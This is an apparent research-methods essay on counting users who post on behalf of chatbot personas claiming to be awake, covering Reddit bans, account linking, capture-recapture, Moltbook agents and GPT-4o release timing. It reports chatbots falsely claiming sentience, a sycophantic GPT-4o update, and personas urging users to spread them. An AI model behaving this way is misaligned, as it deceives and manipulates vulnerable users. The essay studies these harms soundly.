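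| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | 5 or more posts in 2015 | 22,211 | 21% |
| Monti and colleagues | 1 or more posts in the six months before the ban | 70,739 | 20% |

The three studies' membership counts differ by a factor of more than four, although all three describe the same subreddit. The length of the follow-up can also matter, because people who take a break and come back look like leavers in a short study. A persona study that required posts on three or more days would find a smaller and more persistent group than one that required a single post.

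Many of the people who stopped would have done so anyway. Chandrasekharan and colleagues matched each member with a user of similar subreddits whose account had a similar age, vote score and number of posts. Of the members, 21.15% stopped posting, compared with 10.49% of the matched users, so only about half of the departures can be attributed to the ban. The two groups differed less in deleted accounts (12.00% of members and 11.18% of matched users).

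The figure was similar after a wider wave of bans in 2020, when Reddit closed nearly 2,000 communities. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024) studied about 17,000 users and found that 15.6% left the site afterwards.

To find out how many users moved, Monti and colleagues looked at Voat, a site that closely copied Reddit and took in banned communities until it closed in 2020. They compared r/fatpeoplehate with r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory that Reddit banned in 2018. They assumed that any rise in new members of the matching Voat community over the next six months, beyond its usual growth, came from the banned subreddit. They then used accounts with the same name on both sites to estimate how many of the people who joined Voat also kept posting on Reddit. Their numbers imply these shares:

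| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 29% |
| Used both sites | 15% | 29% |
| Moved to Voat only | 4% | 20% |
| Stopped posting on Reddit and didn't join Voat | 16% | 22% |

Monti and colleagues think the QAnon users left in greater numbers because the forum was part of their identity, whereas r/fatpeoplehate was a casual activity for many of its users. Persona users seem closer to the QAnon group, since many of them give up their other interests. But a user and their chatbot may not need a community. Someone who mostly posts a chatbot's writing to a forum with no readers can carry on almost anywhere, or stop posting and keep talking to the chatbot in private.

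In the same study, Monti and colleagues estimated that 13,342 people from r/fatpeoplehate and 12,049 from r/GreatAwakening joined Voat. Only 2,596 (about 19%) and 1,315 (about 11%) of them, respectively, had the same username on both sites. If the estimates are roughly right, searching Voat for the old usernames would have missed more than four in five of the people who moved.

r/The_Donald's move to its own website had the same problem, even though the moderators had built the site in advance, advertised it in the subreddit and let users reserve their Reddit names. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, counted 80,002 users in the subreddit in the 120 days before Reddit restricted it, and 38,510 on the new site in the 120 days after. Only 8,651 names appeared in both places.

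Because so many people chose new names, the website seemed to gain many newcomers in its first days. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out the 15 days on either side of the move when they estimated the trend. The number of people posting each day fell by about 65% at the move. Persona communities are unlikely to move in such an orderly way, because most have no shared backup site and their members can scatter to private Discord servers.

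Post counts were again a poor measure of the number of users. The number of users fell by 52% between the two periods, but the total number of posts and comments fell by only about 10%. The users whom Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could match by name typically posted less after they moved, so increased posting doesn't explain the difference, but they had been unusually active before. If the most committed persona users are also the most likely to move, a new forum could look almost as busy as the old one with half as many users.

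### One group of users, several totals

A simplified example shows how far the totals can diverge. Suppose 1,000 people post on behalf of personas in one subreddit, each from a single account. Moderators ban 300 of them, of whom 120 stop posting and 180 resume elsewhere, 90 under their old names and 90 under new ones. Nobody else joins or leaves.

| What the researcher counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Accounts still active in the original subreddit | 700 |
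| Original accounts still active anywhere | 790 |
| People still active | 880 |
| People who have ever posted | 1,000 |
| All names ever seen | 1,090 |

A researcher who returns to the original subreddit finds 700 active accounts, about 20% fewer than the 880 people who are still posting. Following the old names to other forums brings the total to 790. Adding up every name ever seen gives 1,090. That is 24% more than the number of active people, because it includes the 120 who stopped and counts 90 others twice. It is only 9% more than the number of people who have ever posted.

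Repeated bans widen the gap between the number of names and the number of people. If moderators ban 30% of the 880 active people, and the same proportions as before resume posting and change names, about 774 people will still be active but the list will have grown to about 1,169 names, 51% more than the number of active people. A plot of the names alone would show steady growth, even though the group had lost nearly a quarter of its members.

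These proportions are invented, and the real ones probably differ between forums. A user banned from one subreddit can keep posting in others with the same account, so few may change names. But after a site-wide suspension, anyone who returns to Reddit has to use a different account.

### Checks to run

The most useful check is to follow a fixed panel of accounts. The researcher lists every account that met the case definition in, say, May 2025, and every three months records whether each one still posts for a persona, posts only about other things, has gone silent, or has been deleted or suspended. The researcher should do the same for similar accounts without personas. Lopez found that about half of the accounts she tracked stopped posting spiral material, but this is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because many people drop any online interest within a few months.

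A panel can't pick up new users, so the researcher should start another one every few months. It also can't track people who change names. To estimate roughly how many people changed names after a ban, the researcher can count the persona accounts created in the following two weeks and subtract the usual number for two weeks. But some of these accounts will belong to newcomers who were curious about the commotion.

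A comparison of archive copies with later live copies should measure the removal rate separately for each month and each large forum, with the same interval between the two copies each time. Live copies are becoming harder to get. Besides closing its API, Reddit is moving towards showing its pages only to logged-in users, according to Gach (2026), in *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse*.

The researcher should also calculate every total with and without the communities that closed. Suppose a list of 80 subreddits contains 1,200 persona accounts, and 190 of them post only in 20 subreddits that go private during the year. If the study includes those 20 subreddits until they close, its count could fall from 1,200 to 1,010 even if nobody stopped posting. If it leaves them out, the count starts at 1,010 and the closures cannot reduce it, though it may rise when users from the private subreddits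 move to the open ones. A fall that appears only when the closed subreddits are included probably comes from the closures.

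## Turning accounts into an estimate of people

A researcher who follows every account through bans and moves still has only a list of accounts. To estimate the number of people, the researcher has to work out which accounts share an owner and then estimate how many people the search missed.

### Second, shared and automated accounts

Counting accounts overstates the number of people when some users have second accounts. A user may open one to keep the persona away from an account that friends know about. If half of 1,000 persona accounts belong to people who have two each, and the rest belong to people who have one, 750 people run them.

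Shared accounts make the total too low. A couple who talk to the same persona might post from one login, and a small Discord group might give its persona a single account that everyone uses. The posts would not show how many people were involved. Sharing is probably much rarer than having a second account, since most people talk to a chatbot alone.

With some programming, a user can also connect a language model to Discord or Reddit so that it replies automatically. One person could then run both sides of a conversation between personas, like those Lopez saw pairs of users relay by hand. That person still counts once, because they chose the persona and switched it on. AI agents are harder to classify because they can post unattended for weeks on subjects their owners never chose.

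### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, is the extreme case. It opened in late January 2026 and had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, according to *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026).

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned from it that roughly 17,000 human accounts ran all 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more agents with a simple program. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000 agents, some 12% of those registered, had posted or commented.

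In some posts, agents founded a religion called Crustafarianism, which uses a lobster shedding its shell as a metaphor for an agent's memory. Hyde reports that its website claims 1,061 adherents. If these are agents and their owners ran 88 each, the site's average, about 12 people are behind the religion. The real number could be much higher or lower, but the adherent count alone doesn't show how many people are involved.

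It is also unclear how many of the agents were posting on their own. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, describe a site where only verified agents can post. But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that the site doesn't verify or enforce this, so there was no way to tell which of the 175,036 agents in the paper's data were autonomous and which had a person directing them or typing the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people getting past the site's checks to post spam in bulk.

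Li tried to use the timing of posts to tell agents left alone from agents that a person keeps prompting. Agents on Moltbook typically run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person's prompts make the intervals less even. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. One that posts five times in an evening and then not for three days scores well above 1.

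Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li takes as a sign of human influence. The other 29.9% fell in between. Most of the 55,932 agents in Li's data had posted too little for the method to classify them.

Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown after the security failure, when owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li attributes to unattended agents having to wait for their owners to notice the outage. But over the first few days, 47.9% of active accounts had regular timing, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li attributes this to unattended agents returning before the humans did because they needed no attention. These explanations can't both be right, so the score is a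 rough guide to how an account runs and doesn't prove who runs it.

A researcher could still use timing on Reddit to pick out accounts for a closer look. People sleep, so an account that posts every four hours around the clock is probably running unattended. High volume is another clue. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one Moltbook account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, averaging about one every three and a half minutes.

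Many Moltbook accounts would meet the case definition if it did not distinguish people from AI agents. Li, Ma and colleagues found that agents wrote a great deal about their own identity and consciousness, and a commenter under *The Rise of Parasitic AI* spotted one that signed its messages with the alchemical symbol for fire. An agent that claimed to be awake on three different days would count as a repeated poster, even though its owner might have set it up to answer email and never read the posts.

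*When Agents Talk* explains that each agent follows text files written by a person, including one called SOUL.md that sets out the agent's beliefs and personality. A SOUL.md file that describes an awakened being is much like a spore, and the person who wrote it can reasonably be counted. If the file only describes a helpful secretary, the owner shouldn't be counted, whatever the agent later posts. A researcher who sees only the posts can't tell which kind of file an agent follows, so Moltbook accounts should be totaled separately and left out of any estimate of people.

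### Linking accounts that share an owner

Comparing persona names is the easiest way to start looking for duplicate accounts. If two accounts speak for personas with the same long invented name, they probably belong to the same person. But chatbots tend to reuse names. Gemini kept returning to personas like "Resonance" and "Weaver" when it repeatedly revised itself, so two strangers could easily each have a persona called Weaver.

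Joint signatures are more distinctive, but the title alone is weak evidence because many users call themselves "Flamebearer" or something similar. Someone who opens a new account to start fresh may also choose a new signature.

Whether repeated text is good evidence that two accounts share an owner depends on the kind of text. Two accounts that post the same story of how a particular persona awakened almost certainly have one owner, but accounts that post the same seed may be unrelated. Spores are better evidence than seeds, but their wording can change. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. If that person had two accounts, each might contain a different version.

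Writing style is even less reliable. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* suggests checking whether an account's style is consistent across its posts, but Li found hardly any such consistency in Moltbook accounts. Style can also mislead when counting dyads on Reddit, because two strangers who both use GPT-4o may sound alike, and someone who moves a persona from GPT-4o to Claude may seem to be two people.

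Comment timing can link accounts even when their wording differs. Four Moltbook accounts posted 32% of all comments, and when more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four, but their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, and Li concedes that this counts against a single operator. Someone grouping accounts by similar wording would probably have counted these as four people.

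Even a good matching rule produces false links when it has many pairs to check. Comparing 600 accounts with 400 others means checking 240,000 pairs, so a rule that wrongly links one pair in 10,000 would produce 24 false links. Requiring two kinds of evidence, such as the same persona name and the same awakening story, would remove most of these but would also miss more true links.

A researcher can estimate how many true links a rule misses by testing it on users who openly mention an earlier account. If the rule finds 80 of 100 such pairs of accounts, it misses about a fifth. It probably misses more among people who want to hide the connection. Linking accounts across sites would require Reddit's permission or the users' consent, so the safest method is to recruit volunteers who supply all their usernames.

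### Estimating the people nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching more later. If 30% of the later catch is marked, the earlier catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. Capture-recapture applies the same reasoning to two incomplete lists of people.

Suppose that a keyword search finds 600 people who post on behalf of personas, and a separate search that follows accounts from forum to forum finds 400. After merging duplicate accounts, the researcher finds 120 people on both lists. The keyword search therefore found 30% of the people on the link list. If it also found 30% of everyone, then its 600 people are 30% of the total:

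total = 600 × 400 / 120 = 2,000

The two lists contain 880 different people, and an estimated 1,120 more are on neither list, for a total of 2,000. The 95% interval for that total is about 1,730 to 2,250, which accounts only for chance.

The method assumes that the researcher recognises everyone who appears on both lists. Missed links make the estimate too high. If 30 more people were on both lists under different names, perhaps after a ban, the true overlap is 150 and the estimate should be 1,600 rather than 2,000. That is below the lower end of the interval, which doesn't account for missed links, so they can cause a larger error than chance. Adding 24 false links to a true overlap of 120 would instead make the estimate too low, reducing it from 2,000 to about 1,670.

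Everyone on the lists must also be a real case. If 50 of the 600 people on the keyword list were role-players who appeared on no other list, the correct estimate would be about 1,830.

The lists also have to cover the same dates, because people come and go. Suppose 2,000 people are posting at any one time, and between spring and autumn half of them stop and are replaced by newcomers. A spring list of 600 would contain only 300 people who were still posting in autumn. An autumn list of 400, a fifth of those posting at the time, would include 60 of these 300, and the formula would give 600 × 400 / 60 = 4,000. That is twice the number posting at either time, and 1,000 more than the 3,000 people who posted in total.

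### Heavy cross-posting and a third list

Capture-recapture also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. This probably doesn't hold for persona users, because someone who posts the same introduction in twelve subreddits is easy to find by any method. The link-following search depends on cross-posting, so it favours these people even more. That search should at least start from accounts that the keyword search didn't supply, or one list will partly be a copy of the other.

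Suppose there are 2,000 people, and 200 of them cross-post heavily. The keyword search finds 180 of these heavy posters and the link search finds 160, with 144 on both lists. Of the other 1,800 people, the keyword search finds 420 and the link search 240, with 56 on both. The lists again contain 600 and 400 people, but the overlap is now 200, so the estimate is only 1,200. It is 800 too low because the heavy posters, who are easy to find, increase the overlap and make both searches look more thorough than they were.

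One solution is to estimate the two groups separately. For the heavy posters, 180 × 160 / 144 gives 200, and for the others, 420 × 240 / 56 gives 1,800. Both answers are right only because everyone within each group was equally easy to find. In practice, a researcher would have to divide people by how often they post and in how many subreddits, and some people in every group would still be easier to find than others.

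A third list helps because it can show people whom both searches missed. Suppose 200 of the same 2,000 people answer an invitation to take part in a study and disclose their usernames. The researcher can then look up each volunteer on the other two lists:

| Found by | Volunteers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Both searches | 20 | 180 |
| Keyword search only | 40 | 360 |
| Link search only | 20 | 180 |
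| Neither search | 120 | Unknown |

In each row with two known numbers, there are nine other people for every volunteer. If the same holds for people whom neither search found, the unknown number is 9 × 120, or 1,080. The total is then 2,000, which is correct even though the two searches favoured the same people.

Volunteers are unlikely to be so representative. If most were heavy posters, the top row would have far fewer than nine others per volunteer, so the researcher would at least see that something was wrong. Statistical models can allow for such links between pairs of lists. But two models may fit the known numbers equally well and still give different estimates of the unknown one, so a careful study would publish the range of totals from its reasonable models.

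No number of lists can reveal users who had no chance of being on any of them. These include users who post only on a private Discord server and users who have a persona but never post.

### Users who never post

A commenter on Lopez's essay pointed out that the estimate of people affected depends on how much a persona changes its user's posting habits. Most people write little or nothing online. If that is also true of people with personas, the commenter argued, over a million could plausibly be affected. But if personas are effective at getting their users to spread them, almost everyone affected will post on a forum, and a few thousand is about right.

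With 5,000 people posting, the number affected depends entirely on the share who post:

| Share of affected people who post | People affected |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 10,000 |

Every row in the table scales with the number of posters. Lopez's estimates of that number range from about 2,000 to tens of thousands, which could change the total by a factor of ten or more, but varying the share of affected people who post changes it by a factor of a hundred in this table. Even with a perfect count of posters, we would therefore know little about how many people are affected.

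The commenter saw evidence for both sides in the account histories. Many of the accounts had been inactive before the persona appeared, which suggests that the persona led its user to post. But their owners already had Reddit accounts, which suggests that they were already likelier than most people to post. About 30% of the accounts were new, which favours the missionary theory a little, unless their owners also had older accounts.

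All of this evidence comes from people who posted. Their histories can show that personas changed what they did, but not how many other users had a persona and told nobody. Personas probably also differ in how strongly they urge their users to post. Suppose that 8,000 people have personas that urge them to post and half of them do, while another million have personas that don't, and one in 1,000 of those people posts anyway. Then 5,000 people post, and 80% of them have a persona that urged them to. A researcher who read their accounts would find plenty of support for the missionary theory, even though just over a million people had personas and most of them weren't urged to post.

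The figure of a million also depends on what "affected" means. Someone whose chatbot spent one evening claiming to be awake and someone who has spoken for a persona every day since April could both count. The figure is easier to believe if it includes people of the first kind.

### OpenAI's figures

The best check on these totals would start from chatbot users instead of forum posts. OpenAI can do this, and its latest published rates appear to be from October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

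*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in early October 2025. The rates therefore correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Some users appear in both groups, so the numbers can't be added.

These numbers suggest that a million people could have personas, but they don't establish it. Someone in a manic episode may use ChatGPT without it ever taking a name, and someone whose ChatGPT has a cheerful, talkative persona may show no sign of illness. OpenAI's category of emotional attachment covers people who seem attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, health or obligations, and many of them may be attached to ordinary ChatGPT without a persona.

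False alarms could also account for much of either figure. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, but it gives no error rate. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms.

A weekly rate also differs from a count of everyone affected so far. If each episode lasted three months and the rate stayed the same, about five times as many people would be affected at some point during a year as in any one week. The October figures came too late to measure the spring 2025 wave. By October, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5, and OpenAI was moving some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer.

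Updating the figures with the latest user numbers would mix data from two years and possibly two definitions of a user. IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI study, gives more than a billion ChatGPT users in August 2026 but doesn't specify whether this is a weekly figure. At the 2025 rates, a billion users would include 700,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with heightened attachment, but OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with those of 2025.

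### Surveys

Population surveys include people who never post, but the published ones cover much more common uses of AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a survey in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship, and another in which 24% had used chatbots for mental health. An estimated 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. Tens of millions must have had such conversations, but the surveys don't show how many met a persona that claimed to be awake.

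The wording of the question also has a large effect on survey results. Among American teenagers, 13% reported using generative AI for emotional support in one survey, and 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship in another. In a third survey, 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year. That last figure can't be turned into a number of users, because a whole class may know the same user.

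OpenAI and MIT ran a survey closer to the subject, for a study of ChatGPT's effect on users' emotional well-being. The New York Times's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) reports that researchers analysed answers from more than 4,000 users in the autumn of 2024, before Lopez's earliest cases. The survey was also too small to measure something this rare. If a million of ChatGPT's 800 million users had a persona, a random sample of 4,000 would contain about five of them. If 10,000 did, it would most likely contain none.

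False reports would still limit a larger survey that asked the right question. If one million people had a persona to report, a survey of 10,000 ChatGPT users would produce about 12 true reports. If one respondent in 500 ticked the box by mistake or as a joke, it would also produce 20 false ones. Such a survey could rule out a total of ten million people, but it couldn't distinguish a total of a few thousand from one of several hundred thousand. Interviewing everyone who ticked the box would help a good deal.

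### Case files and chat logs

Support groups and doctors have found people who might never appear in a search of Reddit. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). A search of psychiatrists' case notes, cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Like Lopez's 115 accounts, these are minimum counts, but they count people who came to harm, so they include some who never had a persona and leave out contented users who did.

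The chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, a Stanford-led study, come closest to showing what a persona looks like in private. They came from 19 people, some of whom answered a survey about harm from chatbots, while others came through the Human Line Project or journalists. The study excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so it can't be used to estimate how common delusions or personas are among ChatGPT users in general.

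The logs show how misleading it would be to estimate the number of people from a count of messages. They contain 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people, an average of more than 20,000 per person, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their own messages. If the chatbots wrote about half of the messages, they claimed to be sentient in about 41,000 of them.

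A researcher could estimate the missing number, the share of affected people who post, by asking the same participants whether they had ever posted on behalf of a persona. If five of the 19 had, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 51%, so 5,000 posters would imply roughly 10,000 to 55,000 affected people. That range accounts only for chance, though. People who contact a support group or a journalist have already chosen to tell someone, and they may be much more likely than other users to have posted.

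OpenAI could make a better estimate from data it already has by searching a random sample of conversations for a named character that claims to be awake, having people check the results, and counting the users. It could also count how many of those users had asked ChatGPT to write an introduction for a forum. That would underestimate the share who post, because some users would have copied the persona's words to Reddit without asking for an introduction. But this would be the first estimate to include people who never posted.

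## Dating the onset against model and memory releases

Lopez traced the vast majority of her cases to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for most of 2024 and 2025, so a change by OpenAI may have set off the wave of spring 2025. To find out, a researcher needs the date each user's persona began (the onset) and a dated list of OpenAI's changes.

### What OpenAI changed

Most of the dates below come from a timeline that Dai and colleagues compiled from OpenAI's release notes, announcements and other official pages. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* is the source for the changes of 27 March and 10 April 2025. A commenter there also lists 27 March, along with an update on 29 January, and links to OpenAI's release notes. The final retirement date comes from TechRepublic.

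| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | ChatGPT gains saved memories |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 30 July 2024 | Advanced Voice Mode, for spoken conversation |
| 20 November 2024 | GPT-4o update for creative writing |
| 29 January 2025 | Another GPT-4o update |
| 25 March 2025 | GPT-4o can generate images |
| 27 March 2025 | Another GPT-4o update |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT can draw on past chats |
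| Late April 2025 | An update makes GPT-4o excessively flattering |
| 29 April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws that update |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o |
| A few days later | GPT-4o returns |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o |

Lopez gives 28 April as the release date of the flattering update. It was probably released a few days earlier, because by 29 April users had complained so widely that OpenAI withdrew it.

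Between 25 March and 29 April 2025, OpenAI also released o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and it dropped the older GPT-4 on the same day it added memory of past chats. Whichever week the wave began, some release would have come shortly before it, so timing alone is weak evidence that any one release caused the wave.

The list is also incomplete, because companies can change a model without announcing it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When the researchers repeated a test two months later through the same API address, the model's behaviour had completely reversed. If OpenAI made a similar change to GPT-4o in early 2025, a timeline built from its announcements would miss it.

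### Lopez's case for the March update

Lopez found almost no cases that matched the full pattern before January 2025, a small number in the first months of that year, and a sharp rise at the start of April. She thinks the 27 March update was the main cause because it came just before the rise. Many people blamed the flattering update, but it came out about four weeks after the rise began.

Her other main suspected cause is the memory of past chats. Users said it contributed, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, after the rise had started. Lopez considered whether OpenAI had been testing the feature on some users in the preceding weeks, but doubted that such a test would have been large enough to explain the boom. She still thinks memory mattered, and pointed out in the comments that GPT-4o had been available for almost a year before the boom, so the model alone couldn't explain the timing.

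One of her cases, a man who seems to have used only DeepSeek, fits none of these explanations. He also started at the beginning of April, and no update to ChatGPT could have changed DeepSeek's responses. A single case may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to look for causes that affected users of every chatbot, such as news coverage or seeds passed around on Reddit.

### The lag between onset and first post

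Lopez's argument depends on whether the rise at the start of April was in onsets or in posts. Posts lag onsets because a user has to meet a persona, talk to it for a while and decide to tell people about it before posting on Reddit. In Lopez's composite story, the awakening happens in April and the introduction follows in May. That suggests she dated many cases by when users later said their personas had awakened, but she doesn't report how many users gave a date.

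Suppose the first post comes two to six weeks after onset. If the 27 March update caused a persona that began the same day, the first post would appear between 10 April and 8 May. That period includes the release of memory, the flattering update and its withdrawal. If the release of memory caused the persona, again on the same day, the first post would appear between 24 April and 22 May, so a first post on 1 May would fit either explanation.

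The lag also makes a sudden change look gradual. In the example below, the number of new personas jumps from 10 to 100 a week on 27 March, and equal numbers of users first post two, three, four, five and six weeks after onset:

| Week beginning | New personas | First posts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 10 | 10 |
| 27 March | 100 | 10 |
| 3 April | 100 | 10 |
| 10 April | 100 | 28 |
| 17 April | 100 | 46 |
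| 24 April | 100 | 64 |
| 1 May | 100 | 82 |
| 8 May | 100 | 100 |

A researcher who saw only the posts would find that their number began to rise in the week OpenAI added memory and kept rising through the release and withdrawal of the flattering update. Memory would seem to have caused the rise and the update to have added to it, although in this example neither had any effect.

The same arithmetic can weaken the case that the March update caused the rise. If the rise Lopez reports at the start of April was in first posts, a lag of two to six weeks would put the onsets between 18 February and 18 March, before the update. Her explanation works only if she was dating onsets, or if users posted within days of onset.

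The range of two to six weeks is a guess. Lopez saw several users describe the awakening as taking a few days. In the one transcript that seemed complete, the user described events as taking 24 hours, although the conversation appeared to span a few weeks. A researcher could measure the lag directly by finding introductions that include the date the persona awakened and comparing it with the date of the post.

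### Was the pattern older?

Several commenters objected that the pattern began before 2025. One traced it to Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023, and to LaMDA, a Google model that the engineer Blake Lemoine had declared sentient in 2022. In this commenter's view, Sydney had already spread into training data and recruited people to help. Lopez agreed that the personas had precursors, but replied that she had meant the whole life cycle, in which a user awakens a persona and then starts projects on its behalf. She reworded the essay to make this clear.

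The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a case. Well before 2025, some chatbots claimed to be conscious and some people believed them. If a case is any account that has posted a conscious persona's words, the first ones probably date from 2023 or earlier. Lopez's date may be right if the account must also have offered strangers a seed.

Her method would also have missed many earlier cases. She searched in the summer of 2025, when someone who had spoken for a persona from June to September 2024 and then lost interest would have been much harder to find. Another commenter claimed to have been affected for 18 months, which puts the start before January 2025 unless they wrote after June 2026. However, this commenter also described themselves as very different from the usual spiralist.

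Spread by contact at a constant growth rate would also produce the sequence Lopez describes, of almost nothing, then a trickle, then a surge. If three people a week acquired a persona in early January and that number doubled every three weeks, it would reach 48 by late March. Anyone browsing Reddit would have noticed the personas only around the beginning of April, even though the growth rate had never changed. One commenter similarly suspected that a particularly effective prompt had evolved and spread. A researcher could check this by plotting weekly onsets on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth would form a straight line and a release that sped it up would bend the line.

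### New users and new images

OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o on 25 March, only two days before the change Lopez considers the most likely cause. The image generator is another possible cause because it may have attracted many new users. If a constant share of users develop a persona, more users will produce more cases even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

But growth in users alone is unlikely to explain a sharp rise. If ChatGPT went from 400 million to 500 million users and one in 100,000 developed a persona, cases would rise by 25%, from 4,000 to 5,000. For growth alone to triple cases to 12,000, the 100 million new users would have to produce 8,000 of them, making new users eight times as likely as existing ones to develop a persona.

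The Human Line Project's reports of harm from chatbots give some evidence against this. Morrin and colleagues found that the 64 people whose reports said how long they had used chatbots had a median of 12 months' use. The last report arrived on 2 February 2026, so at least half of those people had started by early February 2025, before the image generator came out. But these people came to harm, and many may never have had a Spiral persona.

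The image generator could also have affected existing users. In April 2025, the mix of topics on r/ChatGPT changed so much that Dai and colleagues' monitoring method had to work out a new set of topics. One of the two new topics was requests for personalised AI images, and some users asked for pictures based on what ChatGPT knew about them. Such requests could easily lead to a conversation about how ChatGPT sees itself and its user, and then to the user giving it a name. The image generator and the model update were released only two days apart, so even perfect onset dates would barely separate their effects. The researcher would also need to know whether the users had been making images when their personas appeared.

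### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

Dai and colleagues' study of r/ChatGPT is the best published record of what changed on Reddit and when. They first identified what people were posting about. Software converted each post's title and text into numbers representing its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that looks for a limited set of patterns in such numbers, then found 128 recurring features. Each post could have up to four of them.

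GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, described each feature from examples. Dai and colleagues dropped 42 features that were generic, rare, or about images or product releases. They had the model label posts for the other 86, asking three times about each label and taking the majority answer. For each feature, they calculated the share of each day's posts that had it and averaged the shares over 30 days.

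They then tested whether these trends changed direction at any of twelve major OpenAI releases. Their model draws a line that can bend only on those dates:

share on day t = β₀ + Σ γⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting level, τⱼ is the date of release j, and γⱼ is how much the slope changes on that date. The term max(0, t − τⱼ) is zero until the release and then grows by one each day. Suppose a feature stays at 0.6% of posts until GPT-4o comes out, when its slope rises by 0.003 percentage points a day. The line reaches 0.9% 100 days after the release. If a later release lowers the slope by the same amount, the line becomes flat again.

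To find out whether the bends depended on a few unusual posts, Dai and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 bootstrap samples. Each sample had as many posts as the original data, drawn from it at random, with some posts appearing more than once and others not at all. They called a bend stable if it appeared in at least 50 samples.

| Feature | Share in January 2023 | Later share | Release at which it began to rise |
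|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | GPT-4o (79 of 100 samples) |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | GPT-4o (63 of 100) |
| Poetic language | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode (87 of 100) |
| AI sentience | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode (53 of 100) |
| Naming ChatGPT | 0.5% | 1.4% (April 2025) | No stable date |

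Emotional posts therefore began to rise in May 2024, almost a year before Lopez's surge. GPT-4o is a reasonable but uncertain explanation for the rise. OpenAI had released saved memories two weeks earlier, and that date wasn't among the twelve, so any change in the trend it caused would probably be attributed to GPT-4o. The bootstrap can't separate the effects of the two releases, because every sample uses the same twelve dates. Dai and colleagues note that many releases may be related, and they don't claim to have shown causation.

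Dai and colleagues also examined how early someone watching the forum could have noticed the rise. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets each day that a topic's share is more than 5% above its past average, gaining money when it is and losing money otherwise. The method sends an alert when the gambler reaches ten dollars, because the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most 10% if the topic hasn't grown by that much. To keep the same overall risk of a false alarm, the alert threshold for each topic rises to 30 dollars when watching three topics and 640 dollars when watching 64.

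| Topic | Alert when watching 1 topic | 3 topics | 64 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI as a therapist or confidant | 20 October 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | 30 December 2024 | 8 February 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | 5 March 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 28 May 2025 |

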